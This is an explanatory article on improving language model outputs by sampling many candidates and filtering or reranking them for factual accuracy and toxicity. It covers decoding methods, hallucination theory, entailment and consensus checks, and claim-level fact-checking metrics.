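# Generating many candidate outputs and filtering them for factual accuracy and toxicity

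## Why one high-scoring output may be false or toxic

Generating many candidates and filtering them can make a language model's output more reliable without changing the model. The model, here called the *generator*, writes several answers to the same prompt. Each complete answer is a *candidate*, and together they form the candidate set. A second model or program then evaluates them. It is a *filter* if it accepts or rejects each candidate separately, and a *reranker* if it scores them so that the system can return the one with the highest score. Generating N candidates and returning the reranker's top one is called *best-of-N*. Here, builders want to avoid false statements and toxic language. An output is *acceptable* if it actually meets the stated requirements, whether or not the filter accepts it.

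A language model's score for an output is a probability, which does not measure whether the output is true or harmless. Taking only the highest-scoring output would be simpler than filtering many candidates, but that output could be false or toxic.

### From token probabilities to a finished text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

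P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows, and even an excellent long text has a tiny probability.

Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system has the hottest surface, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the model can give only these five answers:

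| | Answer | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun." | 0.32 | false |
| B | "Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat." | 0.26 | acceptable |
| C | "Venus, at about 465 °C." | 0.20 | acceptable |
| D | "Mercury." | 0.12 | false |
| E | "Venus, as any idiot knows." | 0.10 | true but insulting |

The correct answer, Venus, has a total probability of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for Mercury. But the most probable single text is false, because the model splits the probability of Venus across three wordings and that of Mercury across only two.

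A decoding method is the rule that turns such probabilities into a text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step. If we treat the first word of each answer as one step and the rest as a second, greedy decoding picks "Venus" (0.56), then the most probable continuation of "Venus", and arrives at B. *Beam search* keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each by every possible token, retains the best few and repeats. With two beams, it keeps both "Venus" and "Mercury" after the first step, compares all five completions and returns A. Beam search is more thorough and finds a more probable text, but A is a worse answer than B. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that both methods approximate a search for the *mode*, the single most probable text.

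Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so A comes up 32% of the time. *Temperature sampling* first divides the logits by a constant. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Venus" as the first word from 0.56 to 0.62, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.53. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. *Nucleus sampling* keeps, at each step, the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, and discards the rest. The two harmless continuations of "Venus" have a combined probability of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes the insult because it is rare. If the prompt were a quarrel copied from a web forum, the insult might be the common continuation, and nucleus sampling might discard the polite answer instead.

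### What the most probable text looks like

Machine translation provided an early and extreme example of this problem. Researchers relied on beam search because there were too many possible translations to check individually, but they did not know how often it missed the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds it. Adding a token cannot raise a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences tested, the most probable German translation was the empty string.

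Exact search, which always finds the model's most probable output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten beams scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable output on 57.7% of the sentences. Dividing the model's score for each output by the output's length, a common fix, removed the bias towards short outputs, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search.

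Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a defect of the model. A year later, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blamed the decision to search for the mode. They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from translation models and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. For sentences like those in the training data, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other domains, it stayed below 1%. When the empty translation appeared among a sentence's samples, it did so about once in 1,000. The mode was therefore a rare event, only slightly more probable than many other translations, and they called it "essentially arbitrary". Welleck and colleagues repeat an illustration with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence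 is very unlikely to occur.

Even a perfectly trained model can give its highest score to a bad output. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten fixed junk strings occasionally replaces the abstract. Because the good abstracts share their probability among so many texts, the model's most probable output (its mode) is junk unless the junk rate is below about 8 × 10^-30. A random sample from the same model would almost never contain junk. In other cases, the mode is better than a random sample. If one word in ten of a 100-word story is randomly misspelled, the mode has no errors, while an average sample has ten.

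Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an open general-purpose model from early 2023. The mode, or highest-scoring output, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. In two versions further trained to follow instructions, the figure fell to 16% and 7.7%. These models are small and old, and empty outputs are hardly a concern with current systems. A more useful detail today is that the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty mostly asked for a single fact. For short factual questions, the highest-scoring output tends to be a proper sentence, but it may be false.

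### Probability and correctness

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the basic reason why a high-scoring output may be false. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the texts in a large corpus. It does this by minimising their average negative log-probability, which does not depend on whether the texts are true. The paper concludes that "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." Likewise, if abuse is a typical continuation of some prompt in the corpus, a well-fitted model gives abuse a high probability after that prompt.

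True statements are often more typical than false ones, but the link between probability and correctness depends on which answers one compares. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured this link with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using small open models of up to about eight billion parameters. Across different questions within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often, and this pattern was very clear in mathematics. Among repeated answers to the *same* question, the link was weak and as likely to be negative as positive. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable texts, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

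The model's own probability can help a builder guess which prompts are risky, but it is little help in choosing among answers to the same prompt, which is what a reranker does. For news summaries, Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021), in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, compared the top-scoring output of beam search with the other outputs for the same article. They found a correlation of only 0.092 between the gap in model score and the gap in overlap with a human-written summary. Probability worked better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximise. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested log-probability thresholds for separating right answers from wrong ones. Raising a very low threshold helped at first, then made no difference, and beyond a certain point did harm because it threw out many correct answers.

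A model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in between 9% and 43% of the false answers that models gave despite having this knowledge, depending on the model, the prompts and how certainty was measured. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had reported the same pattern some months earlier.

Why do fluent falsehoods arise in the first place? Errors in the training text are one cause, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that they would arise even from error-free text. (A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood from a language model.) Their proof turns the generator into a judge. Take a pile of texts, half of them valid and half random errors, and call a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain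 threshold. This judge will misclassify some share of the pile. The theorem then says:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of erroneous texts) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the probability that the model places on texts above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution places on them. Ordinary training tends to make it small. The middle term is also small for a person's birthday, since there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. That leaves the misclassification rate. Spelling follows patterns, so the judge does well on it and the generator rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of those in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that after this first training stage, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

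*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The theorem covers only the first stage of training. Later stages can teach a model to say "I don't know", and a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage declining, since they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and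 made far fewer errors.

The proof implies that judging whether a statement is valid is generally no harder than producing a valid one, which is encouraging for anyone building a filter. But if the training data contain no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, a filter trained on the same data can't distinguish them any better than the generator can, so it needs information from another source.

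### Factuality, faithfulness and toxicity

*Factuality* is agreement with the facts of the world. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a given source, such as the article being summarized or documents supplied by the user. An output can have one without the other. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but false, while one that adds a true date missing from the article is factual but unfaithful. Researchers who study hallucination make a related distinction between *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the prompt, and *extrinsic* errors, which contradict the training data or reality. As an example of an intrinsic error, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word in the prompt has only one.

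*Toxicity* concerns how language affects people more than whether it is true. Typical examples are insults, threats, slurs and text that demeans people for belonging to a group. No definition settles every case, because the same words can be abusive in a reply to a customer and necessary as a quotation in a court report. The builder therefore has to specify which language the application should not produce. Toxicity also needs its own check, because even a perfect fact-checker would accept answer E in the planet example.

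### Retraining, steering and filtering

A developer can address these faults at three points, the first of which is the model itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the developer trains a reward model on people's preferences between outputs, then adjusts the generator's parameters so that its outputs earn more reward without straying too far from the original model. The improvement applies to every output without extra computation per answer. But the developer needs access to the parameters and must train the model again whenever the requirements change, and some of these training methods also make the outputs more alike.

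Steering changes how the model generates text without changing its parameters. At each step, a second model re-weights the candidate tokens, for instance by predicting how toxic the text will become if it continues with each one. *Reward-augmented decoding*, a method surveyed by Welleck and colleagues, adds a reward to the logits of the top few tokens before sampling. This requires the next-token probabilities, which commercial interfaces increasingly omit. It also requires judging unfinished text, and truth in particular often depends on the ending. For example, "Mercury is the hottest planet" is false, but the sentence may continue "in a common misconception".

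Filtering happens after the text is complete, so a filter can check a whole argument or run a search for each claim. The system can also return no answer if the filter rejects every candidate. The filter needs only the generator's outputs, so it works with a model behind a commercial interface, and the developer can tighten or replace it without changing the model. If the system keeps sampling until an exact filter accepts a text, the probability of returning each acceptable text is proportional to its original probability. In the planet example, the system would return B 57% of the time, C 43% of the time, and the others never.

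Filtering requires generating several outputs instead of one, then checking them. It can only select from the answers the generator produced. If the outputs are nearly identical, they may all share the same fault, so Xu and colleagues argue for very large and varied candidate sets.

Kalai and colleagues tested one of the simplest versions of the idea on four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they did and otherwise returned nothing. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers because the check discarded some that were right.

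### The two factors of success

The method succeeds when the system returns an acceptable output. For that, the candidate set must contain one and the system must pick it:

P(success) = P(at least one candidate is acceptable) × P(an acceptable candidate is selected, given that there is one)

The first factor is the *coverage* of the candidate set. The equation is the rule for conditional probability, so it holds for any generator and selection method. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) works out its two extremes. Suppose each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the others. A perfect reranker fails only when all N candidates are unacceptable, which happens with probability ε^N. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability ε, the same as drawing a single candidate.

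In the planet example B and C are acceptable, so ε is 0.54. Five independent draws contain at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.54^5, or about 0.954. What the user gets still depends heavily on how the system chooses:

| Rule for choosing | Coverage | Selection, given an acceptable candidate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no choice | 0.460 | 1.000 | 0.460 |
| Five draws, random pick | 0.954 | 0.482 | 0.460 |
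| Five draws, highest model probability | 0.954 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| Five draws, reranker that is right four times in five | 0.954 | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| Five draws, perfect choice | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.954 |

In the third row, the system ranks the candidates by the model's own probability, so answer A wins whenever it appears, which happens 85% of the time in five draws. This is much worse than a single random draw. With twenty draws, coverage is practically 1, but the success rate falls below one in two thousand.

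Real prompts can fail on either factor. For the birthday question, a few thousand random guesses would almost surely include the right date, but nothing in the candidates shows which one is right, and only an outside record can identify it. When the generator repeats the same misconception every time it answers a question, coverage is zero, and even a perfect filter can only reject every candidate.

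Eikema and Aziz measured both factors on their translation models, though they did not use these terms. They scored translations with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human reference. On sentences similar to the training data, an average random sample scored 25.9 and beam search scored 29.4. *Oracle selection*, which uses the human reference to pick the best of 30 samples, scored 34.8. This somewhat overstates the samples' quality, since the oracle picked them by the same measure used to score them, but it shows that the 30 samples usually included a better translation than the beam search output. A rule that picked the sample most similar on average to all the others, without using the reference, scored 30.2. Its gain over an average random sample was a little under half of the oracle's, and the shortfall came from selection.

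## Checking candidates for factual accuracy

A system can check a candidate summary for factual accuracy by comparing it with the source article. An answer to an open question has no source document, so the system must either search for evidence or compare the candidates with one another. Much of the research on reranking uses news summaries because a human rater can settle doubts by reading the article.

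### Comparing a summary with its article

The usual tool is an *entailment model*, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, the system supplies the article as the premise and the summary, or each of its sentences, as the hypothesis. Suppose an article contains the sentence "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday" but gives no reason for the vote. The article entails "The council turned the plan down" and contradicts "The council approved the plan." It neither entails nor contradicts "The council rejected the plan because of its cost." A faithfulness filter should reject both the contradicted sentence and the one about cost, which the article doesn't support.

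Other checks have a model write questions about the summary and answer them once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the overlap between the two sets of answers. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes rerankers of both types. A question-based check misses any claim its questions don't cover.

*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) warns that entailment models' scores are unreliable when a summary rewords the article freely, and also when it repeats most of the article's words but changes a few important ones, such as a negation. The paper also found higher entailment scores for longer source passages. A builder can limit this length effect by comparing each summary sentence with only the few article sentences most similar to it, but this may leave out a relevant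 sentence.

Copying can defeat an entailment check. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) points out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a "summary" that repeats that sentence should get a perfect score. The paper recommends pairing entailment with a measure of overlap with a human-written summary. That works for evaluating a system, but a reranker has no human-written summary when it runs.

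### The first reranking experiments

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether entailment models could pick a more faithful summary from several candidates. They concluded that models trained on standard entailment data were not yet good enough. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, report that reranking with the best model in that study increased the number of unfaithful top-ranked summaries by 3%. Falke and colleagues attributed the poor results to the difference between the models' training data and news summaries, and to the models' reliance on shortcuts such as matching words.

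A year later, *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) showed that an entailment benchmark poorly predicts how well a model reranks candidates. During training, a model's benchmark accuracy rose steadily while its accuracy at ranking summaries fluctuated. The paper's alternative model judges entailment for each *dependency arc*, a grammatical link between two words. In "The council rejected the plan", one arc links "rejected" to its subject, "council", and another to its object, "plan". This model ranked summaries better than the sentence-level entailment models and a question-based check, and its ranking accuracy was more stable. A builder should therefore choose a filter by testing it on real candidates from the generator, whatever its benchmark score.

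Entailment did help in one early experiment. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* used an entailment model to choose among summaries from four different systems, and the share of faithful summaries rose by almost 5 percentage points. Training the model further on human faithfulness labels improved the selection slightly. Summaries from four systems probably differ more than neighbouring candidates from a single beam search, which would make the choice easier.

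### Decoding, reranking and human ratings

Wan and colleagues first tested how the decoding method affects faithfulness, then added a reranker. They used BART, a summarisation model with 406 million parameters, on two sets of news articles. CNN/DM summaries are several sentences long and copy much of their wording from the article, while XSum summaries are one sentence long and reword the article heavily. The results below include two of their automatic checks. FactCC classifies summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article. DAE uses the dependency arcs described above and counts a summary as wrong if any arc fails. Human raters also judged 200 summaries from each set, with three raters per summary and a majority vote.

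| Method | FactCC, CNN/DM | DAE errors, CNN/DM | Fully factual to raters, CNN/DM | Fully factual to raters, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.6 | 8.2% | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 54.1 | 21.6% | 81.5% | 32.0% |
| Beam search, ten beams | 84.2 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Beam search with reranking | 90.3 | 1.9% | 98.5% | 49.5% |

Beam search did well here, although searching for the most probable text can produce very bad results in translation and in short factual answers. Summarization probably differs because a highly probable summary often stays close to the article's wording, while sampling occasionally introduces a word that the article does not support. Wan and colleagues found that more faithful systems tended to copy more, though the gain in faithfulness was much larger than the loss in rewording.

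They then looked for better summaries among the beam's other candidates. As the number of beams grew, the best candidate's score rose clearly, while the score of the model's top-ranked candidate rose comparatively little. On XSum, going from two beams to ten lowered the top-ranked summary's DAE error rate only from 64.6% to 63.5%. On CNN/DM, the top-ranked summary's FactCC score rose noticeably, from 76.0 to 84.2. The oracle selection used the same metric to choose and score candidates, so the best candidate's score is somewhat inflated.

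In specialised fields, the best candidate can be much more accurate than the one beam search returns. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) summarised radiology reports and measured how well each summary matched the medical facts in the radiologist's own summary. The candidate that beam search returned scored 45.97, while the best of its ten candidates scored 64.35. When the ten came from random sampling instead, the best scored only 49.62. The paper's reranker predicts which medical facts the summary should contain, then picks the candidate that best fits the prediction. It beat earlier methods by 4.84%, but most of the gap between the candidate beam search returned and the best of the ten remained.

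Wan and colleagues combined four metrics in their reranker: FactCC, DAE, the question-based QuestEval, and BS-Fact, which measures how closely the summary's words match the article's in meaning. They set the weights by linear regression on human judgements of faithfulness. On XSum, reranking ten beam candidates raised the share of fully factual summaries from 43.5% to 49.5%, or 12 more summaries out of 200. The share with major errors fell from 44.5% to 36.5%. On CNN/DM, almost all summaries were already factual, and the gain was one summary.

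The raters also compared how informative the summaries were, on a scale from −100 (always the worst) to 100 (always the best). Reranking lowered the score from 8.5 to −2.8 on CNN/DM and from 1.8 to 1.0 on XSum. Raters agreed only weakly on this question, so the smaller drop means little. The larger drop suggests that on CNN/DM the reranker selected summaries with somewhat less useful content, for almost no gain in faithfulness.

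Wan and colleagues also tried steering, which can produce summaries outside the ten that beam search kept. At each step, the system completed the summary for each likely next token and favoured tokens whose completions looked faithful. On XSum, 56.5% of the resulting summaries were fully factual, seven points more than with reranking. Steering was also much slower, so they then trained a model to imitate the improved summaries.

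### Why a better metric score is weak evidence

The automatic scores improved far more than the human ratings. On XSum, the composite reranker raised FactCC from 22.97 to 40.11, while the share of fully factual summaries rose by six points. Wan and colleagues also reranked the same XSum candidates with each metric separately:

| Reranked by | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search's own order | 22.97 | 63.49% | 37.05 |
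| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47% | 37.01 |
| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82% | 37.28 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35% | 41.17 |
| Composite | 40.11 | 51.48% | 40.10 |

Choosing by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left the other two scores unchanged. If the chosen summaries had been much more faithful, the other scores should have risen somewhat too. The highest-scoring of ten candidates may be faithful, or it may be an unfaithful one that the metric scores too high. The reranker therefore *overfits* the metric, selecting for its errors as well as its correct judgements.

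This is especially likely when the metric is weak. On a set of human-rated XSum summaries, FactCC's correlation with the ratings was 0.07, DAE's was 0.03, and the composite's was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Combining metrics helps because an inaccurate candidate must then score well on several of them at once to be selected. However, the composite's good results in the table are partly automatic, since it contains all three metrics shown.

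An average score can also improve without any reader noticing, for example if every summary's score rises from 0.90 to 0.95 but all of them were already free of errors. Asking human raters whether a summary contains a factual error measures what the user cares about, and the reranker has not already optimised for their answers. Human ratings are noisy too, so a builder needs enough of them, from people who check carefully. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared an entailment score with human fact-checks of 200 texts. The score's correlation was 0.81 with the ratings of one of the paper's authors, who had spent a long time on each text, but 0.47 with the majority vote of that author and two crowd workers.

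### Adding consensus

Comparing candidates with one another can help identify factual errors. If 60 of 64 sampled summaries say that a fire broke out in Portland and four say Seattle, Portland is the safer choice, even without checking the article. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding applies this idea by comparing each candidate with a set of sampled outputs and returning the candidate with the highest average similarity to them. Researchers call these samples *pseudo-references* because they stand in for the correct answer, which is unavailable. Eikema and Aziz's rule for selecting translations is an example of MBR.

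Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined consensus with a check against the article. Their method, ConSUM, generates 16 candidates and a separate set of 64 pseudo-references. For each candidate *y* it computes:

consensus(*y*) = average of u(*y*, *r*) over the 64 pseudo-references *r*

score(*y*) = 0.75 × Z(consensus(*y*)) + 0.25 × Z(consistency(*y*))

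The system measures consensus with MENLI (the function u), an entailment-based measure of whether two summaries agree in content. It measures consistency with FENICE or FIZZ, which split a summary into single facts and test each against the article with an entailment model. Z puts both scores on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Consensus has a weight of 0.75 and consistency 0.25, so a candidate one standard deviation above average in consensus and one below in consistency gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The system returns the candidate with the highest total.

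The table shows results for candidates drawn by random sampling, averaged over three summarisation models, with FENICE as the consistency check. Higher is better in every column, so a contradiction score closer to zero is an improvement.

| Selection | FIZZ, CNN/DM | MENLI entailment, CNN/DM | FIZZ, XSum | MENLI contradiction, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.36 | 4.46 | 16.91 | −31.15 |
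| Consistency only | 55.83 | 5.96 | 28.84 | −24.20 |
| ConSUM | 52.44 | 10.44 | 27.79 | −20.36 |
| Consensus only | 47.26 | 11.29 | 26.21 | −18.07 |

All three selection rules score better than no reranking, but their order depends on the metric. Consistency-only reranking scores highest on FIZZ, which works much like FENICE. Consensus-only reranking scores highest on MENLI, which is also the measure it uses for consensus. ConSUM scores between them in every column. These results therefore don't show which rule gives the most faithful summaries. Despite their similar design, FENICE and FIZZ often rank different candidates first. On CNN/DM, choosing by FENICE raised the FIZZ score to 55.83, while choosing by FIZZ itself would have raised it to 84.22.

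Soetedjo and colleagues chose the weight of 0.75 by averaging several normalised metrics. On CNN/DM, FENICE alone and the combination both scored 81.05. On XSum, the combination scored 77.52 and FENICE alone scored 34.67. Consensus seems to add more when summaries reword the article heavily, perhaps because checks against the article are less reliable for such summaries.

In the human evaluation, three raters per article scored summaries of 50 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5. ConSUM with FENICE scored 4.87 for factuality, compared with 4.79 for the ordinary output. ConSUM with FIZZ (4.77) and consensus alone (4.74) scored slightly lower than the ordinary output. A difference of 0.08 on 50 articles is weak evidence of an improvement. The reported agreement between raters, 0.703, also overstates how much they agreed, because it uses only the best-matching pair of raters for each article. Nobody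 rated the consistency-only summaries, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice any benefit from adding consensus.

The raters gave the human-written summaries the lowest factuality score, 4.57. The MENLI scores in the table measure agreement with human-written summaries of this kind, which is one more reason to interpret those scores cautiously.

### When the candidates share a mistake

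Agreement among candidates is also the only check available when there is no source document and no way to search for evidence. It can work well. In the planet example, Venus is the answer in 56% of random draws. If the system draws 25 answers, groups them by planet regardless of wording, and returns one from the larger group, it returns Venus about 73% of the time.

Now suppose that the model has learned a popular misconception and outputs Mercury in 70% of draws. A single draw is right 30% of the time. With 25 draws, Mercury is the majority answer 98% of the time, so more samples make the result worse. Kalai and colleagues accepted an answer only when two draws agreed. In this example, that rule would accept Mercury in 49% of cases and Venus in 9%, so more than five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. Raising the temperature makes the shares more even, but Mercury remains the most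 common answer.

Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it helps detect errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the model hasn't learned a date, it will usually generate a different one each time, and this disagreement suggests an error. But when many texts in the training data repeat the same misconception, the model's answers tend to agree on it. A larger model may make fewer errors that vary and still repeat popular misconceptions. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier and found that larger ones made fewer mistakes about names and other specific facts. They also cite earlier work on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, in which larger models trained on web text were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

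Consensus scoring also penalizes true but unusual details. If only one candidate in 64 mentions such a detail, that candidate's score drops just as it would for a fabricated detail. The system needs outside evidence to tell the two apart.

### Splitting an answer into claims and finding evidence

For a long answer, a single verdict is too coarse, because one paragraph can mix true and false statements. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a typical procedure in four steps:

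1. A language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, short sentences that each state one piece of information.
2. It rewrites the claims so that each makes sense alone, replacing pronouns and incomplete names.
3. A search system retrieves passages for the claims from Wikipedia, the web or a private collection.
4. An evaluator decides whether the passages support each claim.

Suppose a candidate reads: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and moved to Paris a year later." The first step yields three claims, and the second step rewrites the last claim as "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1904." The evidence supports the first two claims and contradicts the third, since she moved in 1891. The candidate's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 2/3.

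The evaluator can be a language model that labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a probabilistic model instead. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. An entailment model identifies where passages support or contradict claims or other passages, and the system uses these links to calculate each claim's probability. This lets it weigh conflicting sources. A claim that stays at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified.

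A mistake in any step can make the result wrong, and many mistakes come from retrieval. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three such checks with human verdicts on 786 claims from biographies. The human raters could search the whole internet.

| Check | Evidence | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70.0% |
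| SAFE | Google Search, five queries per claim | 84.5% |
| BAFE (Zhao and colleagues' own) | a Wikipedia page, then one Google query if needed | 89.3% |

FActScore often failed because the fact it needed was on a different Wikipedia page from the one it checked. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does. FActScore also skips the rewriting step, so it may have to judge a claim like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" with no indication of which film is meant. SAFE's additional searches returned duplicates and fragments that sometimes misled the evaluator. SAFE also took almost half an hour per answer, which is a serious problem when there are dozens of candidates to check.

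A claim that a checker marks as unsupported may still be true. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) checked biographies against passages retrieved from Wikipedia and reported a factual precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark of 183 people and found more than 90% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but most of the gap probably comes from how each check finds and judges evidence. In Jafari and colleagues' tests, unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones for every model and dataset. A filter that treats missing evidence as proof of error may therefore reject many true claims. That may be acceptable in medicine. In other fields, a filter could reject contradicted claims outright and penalize unsupported ones less.

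A filter that requires every claim to pass can reject most long answers that are entirely true. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, built a fact-checking program that searches Wikipedia as often as it needs to, and tested it on 500 claims with human labels. It recognised 90.5% of the true claims, and 92.2% of the claims it marked as supported really were. Those rates are good for single claims, but if the program's mistakes are independent, an entirely true answer with 20 claims has only a 0.905^20, or 14%, chance of passing. This is why checks on long answers usually score the share of supported claims.

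Checking only whether the names in a text appear in the relevant Wikipedia article takes less compute. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, this check agreed with the human fact-checker almost as well as entailment did. It catches invented people and places but misses sentences that falsely connect real names.

### Why factual precision favours short answers

A drawback of ranking long answers by factual precision is that it tends to favour candidates that make fewer claims, because accuracy falls as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the claims were correct at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. Early errors explained little of this decline. When they put a false date into the first sentence, the rest of the biography stayed about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). The main cause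 was that the model used up the facts it could state reliably and moved on to less reliable ones.

Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Marie Curie" and the generator produces three candidates. Candidate A is the single sentence "Marie Curie was a scientist." B is a solid paragraph, and C is a long essay with several mistakes. Precision picks A, which tells the user almost nothing. *Recall at K* corrects this by asking how many supported claims the answer contains, compared with the number K that a good answer should have. F1@K combines the two. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define them as follows:

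recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if that is larger than 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Candidate | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With K = 10, the reranker returns B. Recall cannot go above 1, so C gains nothing from its additional supported claims, while its six unsupported ones lower its precision. With K = 20, the reranker returns C despite those errors. K therefore determines how many errors a more informative answer can contain and still be chosen. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in a collection of model answers. Jafari and colleagues argue that this is brittle, because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the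 user wants.

One proposed system measures recall against an actual list of facts. It retrieves documents about the question, extracts the facts, and has a language model rate each fact's relevance and importance from 1 to 5. It then rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two to get the fact's weight, so a fact with two 5s has a weight of 2, and one with two 2s has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the list for Marie Curie contains her two Nobel Prizes (weight 2), her discovery of radium (2) and her cycling honeymoon (0.5). An answer that covers the prizes and the honeymoon has an ordinary recall of 2/3, but a weighted recall of only 2.5/4.5, or 0.56, because it omits the discovery of radium. A reranker could extract this list once per prompt and use it for all candidates, but the list will lack any important fact that the search misses.

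Longer answers do not always cover many more facts. On one benchmark in Jafari and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact and covered 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%.

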